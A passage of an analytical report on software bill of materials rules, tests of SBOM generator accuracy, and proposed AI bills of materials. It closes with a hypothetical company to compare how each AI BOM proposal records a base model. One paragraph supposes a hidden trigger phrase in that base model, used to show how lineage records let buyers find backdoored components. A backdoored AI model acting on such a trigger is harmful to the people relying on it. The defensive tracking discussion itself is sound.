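FDA introduced the rule gradually. Until 1 October 2023, it generally did not turn submissions away solely because they lacked the new cybersecurity information, and FDA (2023) said it would work with applicants during the review instead. Since that date, companies have had to file most 510(k) applications through an electronic form. In this common type of application, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the form's cybersecurity section lacks accurate answers or the relevant attachments, FDA puts the submission on hold at a technical screening stage. An application without an SBOM would presumably stop there, before anyone assessed the device.

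In its guidance, FDA tells manufacturers that cannot provide the SBOM information to justify the omission, but it does not say which justifications it accepts. The statute has no exception for missing information, so a justification probably helps a company with gaps in its list more than one with no list at all.

A submission that passes the screening can still fail on security. FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to protect against a recent threat. FDA would ask for more data and, if the data were inadequate, would probably find that the device was not equivalent to the older one, which would block this route to market. FDA gives no similar example for an SBOM. According to *MedCon* (Craven, 2025), Chris Reed of the device maker Medtronic told an industry conference that FDA used to have to connect a security problem to a device's safety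 and effectiveness, which was often hard. Since the law changed, Reed said, "FDA can now just say you have bad cybersecurity". Reed thought this was generally a good thing and had yet to see FDA ask for something unreasonable.

The only figures on SBOM deficiencies come from Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy that helps companies with these submissions. Its founder Christian Espinosa reviewed more than 30 letters in which FDA asked applicants for additional information, the latest from August 2026. As Espinosa, in *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*, reports, 90% of the letters raised a problem with the SBOM, more than raised any other issue. The list was rarely missing. FDA's reviewers asked for:

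- the support status and end-of-support date of each component;
- a machine-readable file in place of a PDF;
- hashes and dependency relationships;
- a check of each component against public lists of known flaws.

One letter questioned components that were ten and sixteen years past the end of their life.

This does not mean that 90% of submissions have a faulty SBOM. Espinosa included only letters with cybersecurity content, so the sample leaves out applications that passed without a question on the subject, and the applicants had all chosen to hire the firm. Espinosa acknowledges these limits and adds that FDA has no standard categories for such deficiencies, so the firm created its own. The firm also sells help with SBOMs, so it benefits if readers believe they are hard to get right. The individual requests are better evidence than the percentage, because they match the guidance closely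 and show that at least some reviewers read the lists.

However, in Craven's account of the 2025 conference, neither Axel Wirth of the security company MedCrypt nor Reed put SBOMs among the most common problems. Wirth said the most common problem was inconsistent documents, such as a threat model that does not match the architecture diagrams. He put outdated encryption next, and said MedCrypt had seen FDA reject devices over it. Reed said deficiencies had become the exception at Medtronic, which now gives reviewers a table showing where to find each document they expect. Medtronic is a very large manufacturer with its own cybersecurity policy staff, so its experience may not reflect that of the smaller companies that need a consultant.

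None of these accounts gives the number of submissions that FDA refused because of an SBOM. Blue Goat Cyber claims that it has supported more than 275 submissions and that none was rejected over cybersecurity. If that is right, faulty lists delayed its clients and made extra work for them, but did not stop them from selling their products. FDA can cause more delay and work each time it sends a letter, so a company waiting to sell a product has good reason to supply what the reviewer wants.

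After a sale, a device maker may also face action under the False Claims Act for cybersecurity deficiencies, which Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025) describes as a new enforcement risk.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", roughly any hardware or software on the EU market that can connect to a device or network. A baby monitor and a payroll program could both qualify. The Act became law in 2024 and applies in stages. Annex I, which cyberresilienceact.eu reproduces, requires manufacturers to document the components in their products, "including by drawing up a software bill of materials". The list must be in a commonly used, machine-readable format and cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies".

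A manufacturer keeps the list with its technical documentation, the file it compiles to show that a product meets the Act's requirements. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, can obtain the list with a reasoned request. *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) explains that the Act does not generally oblige manufacturers to publish the list and does not prescribe SPDX or CycloneDX. Trent describes a technical guideline from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security as the practical reference while the European Commission works on more detailed rules. Under the guideline, lists can use recent versions of either format and should include identifiers, hashes, licences and dependency relationships, which is close to CISA's list for components.

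The required depth is the weakest part of the rule. It resembles the top-level minimum that NTIA set in 2021 and CISA replaced in 2026, and a list that went no deeper would have missed Log4j in most of the Java packages that Google counted. An authority could in theory find deeper components by asking the makers of the listed ones for their own lists, but open-source volunteers often have none to give. The Act also requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay, which will be hard for those that know only their first level of components, so some may keep a deeper list than the SBOM rule requires.

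The SBOM duty starts with the main part of the Act on 11 December 2027, a date that Trent still gave in late October 2026. From then on, a manufacturer must assess whether its product conforms before selling it in the EU. For most products it may do this itself, so no official has to see the SBOM before the sale. Enforcement depends on what authorities do after the sale. Article 64 allows fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the essential requirements, which include the SBOM. Nobody can measure compliance yet, because the duty has not begun.

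Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe security incident, has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, and one on an incident within a month of the 72-hour notification (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). The reports go through a single online platform, which Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, describes as live. They reach the national incident response team where the manufacturer is based, its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Organisations that maintain open-source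 software for use in products must also report, to the extent that they take part in development.

Trent notes that several observers think the 24-hour limit already makes SBOMs necessary in practice, fifteen months before they become compulsory. Stored lists would help a company with hundreds of products meet the limit. But the 24 hours start only when the manufacturer becomes aware that a vulnerability is being exploited. A company that does not know what is in its products may find out later, which also pushes back its deadline. The reporting rule therefore gives careless companies less reason than careful ones to keep good lists.

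### The Army's policy of August 2024

On 16 August 2024 Douglas Bush, then the Army's chief acquisition official, signed a memorandum requiring SBOMs in new contracts. The memorandum, *Software Bill of Materials Policy*, applies to current and future programmes on five purchasing routes, from urgent battlefield needs to major weapons and business systems. Programme offices must write contract terms that require vendors "to generate and deliver SBOMs" for covered software, and must pass those terms on to subcontractors at all levels. Covered software includes programs that contractors develop with their own money as well as those the government pays for.

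OMB's M-22-18 allowed agencies to ask for SBOMs but did not require them to, so the Army chose to do so. The Army also went further than FDA or the EU in one respect, by telling the buyer what to do with the lists. Each office has to store them securely, monitor them continuously and use them to manage vulnerabilities and incidents. The office must also settle in advance what the SBOM will contain and which licence rights the Army needs in it, since a vendor might otherwise deliver a list and restrict its use.

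Two exceptions weaken the policy. It does not cover cloud services "at this time", a limit that the Army official Young Bang confirmed in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army Signs Software Bill of Materials*. On that wording, it would also not cover an AI model that the Army used as an online service. The second exception is for commercial off-the-shelf products, the ready-made programs that anyone can buy, for which an office must collect an SBOM only where one "is commercially available". A vendor that has never offered customers an SBOM can apparently sell to the Army without one, and has some reason not to start offering them. Yet the Army most needs a list for these products, because it had no part in developing them.

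The Army gave itself 90 days to produce guidance and sample contract language, and its programme offices another 90 days to use them. Federal News Network's *Army set to require SBOMs for new software by early next year* (2024) accordingly gave February 2025 as the expected date for the rules, after nearly two years of industry feedback. It is unclear whether the offices met that date or how many contracts now contain the clause. The memorandum sets no penalty for an office that leaves the clause out. A vendor that does not supply an SBOM might lose a bid or fail to deliver something it had promised, depending on the solicitation and contract.

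The Army's policy did not automatically end when OMB withdrew M-22-18 in January 2026, although the Army had cited that memorandum as background. By its own terms, the policy remains in effect until the Army replaces it, rescinds it or writes it into a regulation. Defence buyers continued to ask for component lists in the meantime. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) told companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, to prepare bills of materials covering components throughout the supply chain. Golden Dome is a separate programme, so this advice is not evidence of whether Army offices carried out Bush's order.

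### What gave these rules force

The three regimes differ most in who looks at the list, and when.

| | FDA, section 524B | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US Army policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Internet-capable medical devices | Most connected hardware and software | Software under new Army contracts, except cloud services |
| Who checks | FDA | National market surveillance authorities | The programme office that buys the software |
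| When | Before sale | Usually after sale, on request | At delivery and during use |
| Who can see the list | FDA, and users if the maker follows the guidance | The authorities | The Army |
| Start | March 2023 | December 2027 | Planned for February 2025 |

FDA has the strongest position because a company needs its decision before selling a device, so even FDA's nonbinding advice carries some weight. The statute does not mention end-of-support dates or file formats, but reviewers ask about both, and answering is usually quicker than arguing. An EU manufacturer that assesses its own product has no such reviewer, so it has to weigh the work of keeping a good component list against the chance that an authority will ask for it later.

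It also helped that FDA had been reviewing devices for decades before Congress passed section 524B. The SBOM became one more attachment to an application that companies already had to file and specialist staff already reviewed. The EU chose a much broader class of products, which may be part of the reason its minimum is shallow, since a deep list is a lot to ask of every maker of a cheap connected gadget.

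Under all three regimes, companies can keep their lists from the general public. This answers the common objection that SBOMs would help competitors and attackers. It also makes the lists less useful. When somebody discovers a flaw in a widely used library, FDA can identify affected devices from the lists in its files, but a hospital can search its own equipment only if the manufacturers have given it copies. Manufacturers may be slow to provide them. Espinosa found labelling gaps in 70% of the letters, and an SBOM available to users was among the items commonly missing.

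FDA's rule combines all the features that might explain its force: a decision before sale, a single regulator, no duty to publish and a narrow class of products. It is therefore impossible to tell from this rule alone which of them a weaker regime could do without. It is also unclear how accurate the lists are. Espinosa describes SBOMs with missing fields, unsuitable formats and old components, but no case in which a reviewer found a component that the manufacturer had left out. To find one, the reviewer would have to compare the list with the device's software, and FDA does not require manufacturers to submit source code.

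It is also unknown whether section 524B has made devices safer. FDA may be collecting some of the data needed to find out. Its guidance recommends that manufacturers track what share of identified vulnerabilities they patch, how long each patch takes, and how long it then takes to reach the devices in use. It also recommends that they include these figures, when available, in new submissions and some annual reports. If FDA published averages for devices authorised before and after March 2023, outsiders could see whether patching had become faster, but they could not easily separate the effect of the SBOM from that of the patching duty Congress imposed at the same time.

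## Surveys and tests of the component lists that companies produced

Companies mostly share their SBOMs privately, so outsiders can rarely compare a commercial list with the product it describes. Researchers have instead surveyed organisations about their practices and run SBOM tools on open-source projects, whose code anyone can download. Adoption, accuracy and use each need separate evidence, because a company can produce an inaccurate SBOM and a buyer can leave an accurate one unopened.

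### How many organisations produce SBOMs

Published figures on SBOM adoption vary widely. Federal Times (June 2024) reported a survey in which 84% of respondents had not adopted SBOMs. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing SBOMs or planning to. Both figures could be accurate, because an organisation that was only planning to adopt SBOMs would count towards both.

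The 84% is weak evidence. Lineaje, which sells software for managing supply chain risk, surveyed a little over 100 security professionals, most of them at software contractors. Federal Times does not report how Lineaje found them. About 65% said their companies were unaware of Executive Order 14028, so many respondents may have had little to do with federal sales. The article also treats SBOMs as compulsory, but only attestations were due that month. The Linux Foundation has an interest too, because it hosts SPDX. An organisation can also say that it is planning something without committing to it.

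Academic studies give less striking numbers but suggest that adoption is low. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) ranks producing SBOMs among the eleven security tasks that organisations have adopted least. A literature review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), concludes that organisations are adopting SBOMs but that weak tools and a lack of economic incentives hinder adoption.

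Public code archives contain few SBOMs. Zhang and colleagues describe a project that searched more than 94 million repositories and collected 78,000 SBOM files, fewer than one per thousand repositories. But most public repositories are not products for sale, and the count would not include SBOMs that companies give only to their customers.

### Checks against the 2021 minimum elements

Most of the SBOMs that researchers have checked lack at least one of the seven fields that NTIA set as a minimum in 2021, although these fields are easy to check for. Nocera and colleagues audited SBOM files from 186 open-source projects on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and found that only 7% had every field, according to Zhang and colleagues. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested GitHub's built-in SBOM generator on 1,000 popular projects in each of ten programming languages,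 and none of the 10,000 lists met the minimum.

All 10,000 lists lacked the supplier's name. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in the output of three other free generators (Syft, Trivy and cdxgen). These tools almost always filled in component names, versions, identifiers and dependency relationships. A buyer looking up a flaw needs the identifier and version much more than the supplier's name, so the 100% failure rate overstates the lists' shortcomings.

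Missing versions matter more. GitHub's lists gave a version for every top-level dependency in 99% of Swift projects, but in only 41% of Java projects and 30% of Python projects. When a component has no version, GitHub's tool also leaves out all the dependencies beneath it. The transitive dependencies it does list all have versions, so its coverage looks perfect even though the difficult ones are missing.

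A field can also be filled in incorrectly. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Microsoft's generator named a supplier for 62% of the packages it listed in Python projects. When the researchers checked a sample of Python projects by hand, the tool's supplier data was right less than 10% of the time. The supplier's name is often not in the code, so a tool has to look it up elsewhere. The researchers themselves could not verify a supplier for more than a fifth of the packages in their sample.

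CISA's 2026 list adds the licence as a required field, and this field will run into the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of more than 381,000 packages in PyPI, the main public repository for Python. Only 24% declared a licence in the standard SPDX form, and 23% had no licence information. A generator cannot correct these records without guessing, so under CISA's rules many producers will have to declare the licence unknown.

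### Several tools on the same project

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues ran six generators on 3,287 projects and compared the resulting component lists in pairs. Average agreement between the packages in two lists was 8% for C and C++ projects, 13% for Java and 10% for Python.

Two tools lower those averages. ScanCode listed only the project or itself in every case that the researchers examined closely, and ORT's lists overlapped little with the rest. If pairs that include either tool are left out, the published scores average 19% for C and C++, 26% for Java and 20% for Python. The best pair, Syft and cdxgen on Java projects, reached 64%. The headline figure therefore exaggerates how much the more useful tools disagree, though their lists are still not interchangeable.

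The file format also affected which components the tools listed, although it should not. Agreement between Syft and GitHub's tool on C and C++ projects was 32% when both wrote SPDX files and 9% when both wrote CycloneDX. GitHub's tool gets its data from different sources for the two formats. Two buyers of the same product may therefore receive different component lists if they ask for different formats.

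Prado and colleagues looked for the causes. They ran their three generators on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with lockfiles. A lockfile is a record, written when a developer installs a project's libraries, of the exact version of each direct and transitive dependency. The generators reported these average shares of the packages in the lockfiles:

| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
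|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low JavaScript scores come largely from development dependencies, packages that programmers use for testing and building but do not ship. Trivy leaves them out by default. Syft leaves them out for some package managers and includes them for others. In one JavaScript project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages needed to run the program and none of the 4,930 needed only for development. In another project that used a different package manager, it listed all packages of both kinds.

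Leaving development packages out of an SBOM may not be a fault. A hospital that wants to know what runs on its scanners has little use for the manufacturer's testing packages. Prado and colleagues argue that development packages should be included too, because attackers have used them to get into products. Either policy is reasonable, but SPDX and CycloneDX don't specify which one a tool should follow. The researchers propose a standard label on each component showing whether the product needs it to run or only to be built, so that readers can filter the list.

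Some differences are plain errors. When Trivy drops a development package, it sometimes keeps the packages that one depends on and lists them as though the product used them directly. The tool cdxgen skips any folder named "examples". Other differences come from naming. For a package installed under an alias, cdxgen and Trivy list the alias and Syft lists the real name, so a search for one name misses the lists that use the other.

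### How much the tools miss

Two tools can agree and both be wrong, so Bhuiyan and colleagues also compared the lists from four generators with the real dependencies of 600 of their projects. They worked out the real dependencies using each language's own package tools or lockfiles. In each cell below, the first number is the share of real components that the tool found, and the second is the share of its entries that were real.

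| Generator | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 57% / 34% | 38% / 47% | 87% / 88% |
| Microsoft | 66% / 44% | 98% / 79% | 80% / 88% |
| Trivy | 32% / 20% | 55% / 56% | 27% / 65% |
| Syft | 34% / 13% | 37% / 56% | 40% / 64% |

The Java column is the relevant one for the Log4j case. A buyer searching for a library like Log4j would have had a good chance of finding it in a list made with Microsoft's tool. GitHub's tool missed more than half of the components, so failing to find the library in its list would have been only weak evidence that the software didn't contain it. CISA now expects buyers to be able to rely on a missing entry, but on these figures, whether they can depends on the programming language and which tool the producer used.

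A tool's score also depends on the list of components it is checked against. Microsoft's tool found 66% of the Python components in this test but 24% in the hand-checked sample of 100 Python projects by Wang and colleagues. Bhuiyan and colleagues installed each Python project and counted everything the installer fetched. Wang and colleagues counted packages named in the project's files or called for in its code, and found fewer than seven per project. The versions of the tool may also have differed. An accuracy figure for a generator means little without a description of what counted as a component.

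*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) argues that the tools get too much of the blame. In many earlier tests, researchers gave the tools a project file, which lists only direct dependencies and often gives a range of versions instead of an exact one. No tool could derive an exact list from such a file without doing the installation itself. Hoping to settle the debate, Zhou and colleagues gave Syft and Trivy lockfiles for 2,414 projects in four languages and found the resulting lists accurate and consistent.

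Prado and colleagues also supplied lockfiles, and the same two tools still left out more than half of the JavaScript packages. The two teams' results probably differ because they defined a correct list differently, with Prado and colleagues including every development package. But both teams agree that the lockfile is essential. Without one, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM, which can still be a valid file. On Rust projects without a lockfile, cdxgen matched 3% of the correct entries.

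Tools also score well against a lockfile easily, because they read the same file that the researchers use to mark them. A good score shows that the tool copied the lockfile correctly, but not that the lockfile describes the finished product. Code that a developer has pasted in from elsewhere will be missing from both the lockfile and the list copied from it. The generator cdxgen tries to find copied libraries by looking for names and version numbers in filenames, and it gives these entries a low confidence score. This can catch components that no lockfile contains, but it also produced a nonexistent component called "for", version "license".

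All these tests used open-source code, mostly before it was built. A manufacturer can generate its SBOM during the build, as NTIA recommended, and correct it by hand. Its SBOMs may therefore be better than these results suggest, or worse if nobody at the company checks what the tool left out.

### Have the tools improved since 2021?

CISA's July 2026 guidance states that SBOM tools have "advanced far beyond the capability and functionality of tools available in 2021", and it uses better data quality to justify stricter rules on errors. It presents this progress as a response to growing adoption, but its summary cites no measurement of it.

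The best evidence against a general improvement comes from Wang and colleagues, who repeated their experiment in October 2025 with newer versions of all six tools. Average agreement was 7% for C and C++, 9% for Java and 8% for Python, all slightly lower than the year before. However, the comparison starts three years after NTIA's baseline, so it does not show whether the tools of 2021 were worse. Tools can also become more accurate without agreeing more if they follow different policies on what to include.

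Some tools can now record more than they once did. In tests by Prado and colleagues, cdxgen supplied a hash for 98% of JavaScript components and stated at what stage it had made the list. NTIA required neither in 2021, and CISA now requires both. But Syft and Trivy supplied no hashes. CISA is probably right about what the best tools can do, but that does not mean a buyer can rely on an SBOM without knowing how the producer made it.

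Wang and colleagues also compared each tool's lists with those from its version of a year earlier, and found that package agreement averaged only about 50%. Microsoft's tool was fairly stable, with 97% agreement on Java projects, but agreement for ORT fell as low as 3% on CycloneDX lists for C and C++ projects. A vendor that updates its tool may therefore send customers a very different list for a product that has hardly changed.

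### From a component list to a list of flaws

Differences between lists affect which flaws buyers see. Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up the components from all four generators in OSV.dev, a public database of flaws in open-source software. The number of flaws differed significantly between the tools in all ten languages. In nearly all of them, GitHub's lists produced the most matches and Trivy's the fewest.

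A less precise list can produce more matches, because the database returns every flaw ever recorded for a component if the entry has no exact version. For the Python package setuptools, a search with the exact version returned two flaws and a search without it returned six, so four of the alerts would have been false alarms. By contrast, the look-up would have missed flaws in most of the components that Trivy listed for C projects, because only 18% of those entries had a package URL, the identifier that the researchers used for the search.

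An earlier test on Python projects, *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024), reached a similar conclusion. Vulnerability scanners gave the best results with lists from cdxgen. Lists from Syft and Trivy did worse because those tools relied only on the written descriptions of a project's dependencies. GitHub's tool could not make a list for a particular past version of the code, so a customer running an older release might have been checking the components of a newer one.

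Vulnerability scanners produce many false alarms even when the component list is accurate. Zhou and colleagues ran scanners on the lists they had made from lockfiles and checked a set of the alerts by hand. They judged 92% of these to be false, mainly because the program never called the flawed part of the library. Automatically analysing which functions a program calls removed 62% of the false alarms. If it removed no real ones, someone would still have to check about 43 of every 100 alerts, and 35 of those would be false.

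A supplier could prevent many of these alarms with a VEX notice of "not affected". Zhou and colleagues object that VEX only communicates whether a product is affected and shifts the work of finding out to the producer. That is true, but the producer has the source code and can do the analysis once for all its customers. Buyers without such notices may stop reading the alerts. *No Edges, No Verdict* (2026), a study of 78,000 published SBOMs, adds that lists without the links between components are known to increase false alarms further.

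### Whether anybody uses the lists

Software developers use SBOMs on their own code. Zhou and colleagues describe scanners that read an SBOM each time a programmer submits a change and can block the change if they find a serious flaw. There is much less evidence that buyers use the lists they receive from suppliers, although such use was the main purpose of the federal policy.

In 2023 Xia and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and surveyed 65 more, from 15 countries. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* reports that they found organisations were not using SBOMs and needed better tools to do so. The 2025 study's own interviews also found that use of SBOMs from suppliers was "not yet happening", and that some organisations may still have regarded producing them as a box to tick. Both studies are too small to give a reliable percentage, but their findings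 agree despite being two years apart, and a buyer who has tried the process and got mostly false alarms has a good reason to give up.

The response to Log4j is the best-documented case in which SBOMs could have helped. FedScoop reported that none of the nearly 80 organisations consulted by the Cyber Safety Review Board had used software inventories to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. The Board's own finding, quoted in *Cyber Safety Review Board report proposes additional work to make 'SBOM' functional* (Friedman, 2022), is narrower and covers only organisations that already had SBOMs. Organisations without component lists could not have searched them, so their response was not a test of SBOMs.

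The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the organisations that responded best already understood where they used Log4j. This supports the idea behind SBOMs, but they also had more technical resources and well-practised procedures, so it is hard to say how much that knowledge contributed to their success. Israel's National Cyber Directorate, for example, combined scanners with a database of equipment and settings and closed the flaw relatively quickly. Its officials attributed this to having the right people in the right places with the right resources.

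The Board recommended better SBOM tools and asked the government to explore a basic transparency requirement for federal vendors. It based this on what SBOMs ought to be able to do, since it had no example of one working. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare organisations of similar size and skill, some with stored SBOMs and some without, and time how long each took to find every affected product after a flaw became public. They cannot make that comparison with Log4j. The Board had only 90 days for its review and acknowledged that some sectors, including medical devices, might have had a different experience. The FDA now requires SBOMs from manufacturers of new devices, so their response to a later flaw would be a fairer test than the events of 2021.

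## What proposed AI bills of materials ask developers to list

Four texts now describe what an AI BOM might contain beyond the fields of an ordinary SBOM. Two are the specifications of the SPDX and CycloneDX file formats. The other two are lists of recommended contents, one from India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, and one from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries. CISA refers readers of its own minimum elements to the G7 list. None of the four texts legally requires anyone to produce an AI BOM.

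### What the file formats allow

A file format provides fields for facts but mostly leaves authors to decide which to fill in. Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification (SPDX, 2024) covers AI models and datasets as well as ordinary packages and files. It groups its fields into profiles, including one for AI and one for datasets. The AI profile's conformance rules concern only licences. Each AI package must have exactly one declared licence, which its producer states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the SBOM's author believes applies. An author could meet both rules without naming any dataset or base model. In January 2026 SPDX released a first candidate for version 3.1, which extends the format to hardware, services and safety.

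In CycloneDX, a model is a component of type `machine-learning-model`, and a dataset is a component of type `data`. A model's entry can include a model card, a short document describing the model's purpose, performance and limits. The documentation for SBoM, a programming library for CycloneDX files, recommends a card for every model, stating that authors "should" supply one.

A model card contains some facts that a program can use and others that a person has to read. The sample file in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes an invented text-to-speech model. It gives an error rate of 3.2% with a confidence interval and points to a separate entry for the training dataset, so a program can read both. It also warns in ordinary sentences that the model performs much worse in languages other than English and that someone could use it to impersonate people. A buyer would want to know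 about these problems, but a program could not easily compare the warnings with another supplier's.

### India's nineteen elements

CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025) lists nineteen minimum elements for an AI BOM. About half are common in model cards, including the model's type, inputs, outputs, performance, intended uses and uses to avoid. Others cover the developer, the licence, the software libraries, the datasets and their sources, the hardware and the environmental impact.

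No element holds a hash of the model, so a buyer has to identify it by name and version. CERT-In describes the name as a "unique identifier", but Friedman and Leiserson (2026) warn in *Driving AI Transparency* that organisations reuse and abbreviate model names, and that nobody should rely on a name alone. Allan Friedman led the US government's SBOM work at NTIA and CISA.

CERT-In also wants the list to include known vulnerabilities, although NTIA had advised keeping such information separate. CERT-In partly makes up for this by asking suppliers for VEX notices as well. One of its best practices suggests including the model's weights in the AI BOM so that others can reproduce the results. This goes much further than any of the other texts, and a company that sells access to a model would have to give away its product to follow it.

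The guidelines state that AI products supplied to the Indian government "must be accompanied by AIBOM", but this appears under the heading "Recommendations". AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025), a note by an Indian law firm, describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. An Indian agency could still require an AIBOM by contract, much as US agencies could require SBOMs under M-22-18.

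### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 list began as a shorter statement of aims that the G7 agencies published in June 2025. BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents that statement, which proposed broad groups of information, called clusters, and left the detail for later. Between August 2025 and February 2026, experts from the agencies, led by Italy and Germany, added, changed and removed clusters. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published the result, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, in May 2026.

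The agencies state that the elements "are not mandatory" and intend them to supplement the minimum elements for ordinary software. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) advises companies that the guidance could help them meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act, so developers may have a practical reason to follow it.

The seven clusters contain 50 elements, although Friedman and Leiserson count 48. The table sorts the elements by what a program could do with each one. The G7 agencies do not prescribe data types, so the table relies on their descriptions and examples, and a few elements could go in another column.

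| Cluster | Elements | Values a tool can match | Free descriptions | Links to other documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| System level properties | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Models | 13 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Datasets properties | 10 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Infrastructure | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Security properties | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 27 | 15 | 8 |

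The G7 list has 50 elements, about three times as many as the 17 data fields in an ordinary SBOM under CISA's rules. Seventeen of the 50 are nearly the same as CISA's fields, with "model" in place of "component" where the entry describes a part. The other 33 are additions, ranging from the number of parameters in a model (the count of its weights) to the system's uptime.

The 27 values that a tool can match include names, versions, identifiers, hashes and dates. Nine of them describe the list itself, including who wrote it and which tool made it. The other 18 can be used to find a particular system, model, dataset or library.

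Most of the information specific to AI is in the descriptions. For example, "Dataset provenance" covers who contributed the data, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic data. Two honest suppliers could describe the same dataset in very different words. "Dataset sensitivity" would be easier to standardise. Friedman and Leiserson note that no universal scheme exists for it, but think a list of tags could work.

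Links keep the file short, but the linked page can change. A supplier might sign an AI BOM that links to a web page about how it trained a model, then rewrite the page a month later. The signature would remain valid because it covers only the address. Links make sense for known vulnerabilities, where the buyer wants the latest information, but a buyer checking training methods may find a different account from the one that was there on the day of purchase.

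The G7 agencies also ask for less detail about datasets than about models. They list a version, a date and a hash algorithm for a model, but not for a dataset. They do ask for a hash "over the dataset file", but this assumes that the dataset is one file, and the reader also has to know which algorithm produced the hash. Friedman and Leiserson point out that very large datasets and shared collections of documents are difficult to hash. They ask for any equivalent mechanism that can identify the exact version, and suggest a dated release for a dataset that keeps changing. The G7's Models cluster also has no element for the datasets behind a particular model, so an author would have to record this connection in a description, in linked documentation or through the general dependency relationship. CycloneDX has a field for it in the model card.

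### How each text records a base model

A hypothetical company, Brackwater Software, sells TicketMate, a program that drafts replies to customers' emails. Brackwater made its model by fine-tuning Corvid-8B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from Rookery Labs, also hypothetical. Whether a customer can find out that Brackwater used Corvid-8B depends on which proposal for AI bills of materials Brackwater follows.

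| Text | Where Corvid would appear | Could a tool follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3 | In a relationship stating that one model descends from another | Yes |
| CycloneDX | In the list of ancestors under "pedigree" | Yes |
| G7 minimum elements | In the "Model description", or in a "largely derived from" relation in the metadata | Only in the relation |
| CERT-In guidelines | Nowhere specific | No |
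| CISA's software elements | Nowhere specific | No |

CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs in order to operate. A library fits this definition because the program stops working without it. But once Brackwater has finished training, its weights can run without the original Corvid files, so Corvid does not fit. It would fit only if Brackwater shipped an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs on top of the original model.

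CycloneDX can handle this because software developers often copy and modify libraries, and it already lets them record the original library under the same "pedigree" heading. According to the SBoM documentation, a pedigree can also include variants whose exact relation to the component is unknown. That could help with a model that somebody merged from several others without keeping good records.

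CERT-In recommends tracking a model's lineage as a best practice, and mentions versions, retraining and modifications. Brackwater could therefore follow that advice by recording its own model's history from version 1.0 onwards, without naming Corvid.

The G7 list is the most confusing of the four on this point. Its examples for "Model description" include lineage, along with the model's capabilities and known limitations. Lineage here covers models used for fine-tuning and for distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Separately, the metadata include a dependency relationship, which can record that one component "is largely derived from" another. The agencies wrote this definition for software, and mention copied and modified programs as its uses. They also describe the metadata as information about the SBOM, not individual components, so an author might reasonably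 not look there for a place to record a base model.

Suppose someone discovers a hidden trigger in Corvid-8B version 1.1, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. A hospital with 300 products wants to know which of them contain a model made from it. If the suppliers used CycloneDX's ancestor field with a precise identifier, a tool can search all 300 files and return a list. If they described each model's origin in prose instead, one may have written "fine-tuned from Corvid 8B", another "based on an open model from Rookery", and a third "outperforms Corvid-8B". A search for the name would miss the second and wrongly flag the third. A language model could interpret many of these descriptions correctly, but it could not supply a version number that a supplier had left out.

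The G7 list lets suppliers record lineage in either way, so the hospital would have to search both. It would also have trouble with the word "largely", because the agencies do not explain whether a model that learned from another model's outputs, and may contain none of its weights, is "largely derived" from it. The "Model producer" element could help a little, because it can name every company involved in training or fine-tuning. A search for Rookery would find TicketMate, but it would also find every product built on any other Rookery model.

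An empty lineage entry would be even less useful, because it could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch, doesn't know where it came from, or prefers not to tell. The G7 agencies tell authors to state when a version or a model's hash is unknown, but give no such instruction for lineage.

A structured entry can still lack the details that would reliably identify a model. In CycloneDX's sample, the base model's entry has a name, a version, a description and links to two documents, but no hash, package URL or publisher. A tool would have to match the model by its name, `base-phoneme-model`, which any company could have chosen.

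### TicketMate's AI BOM

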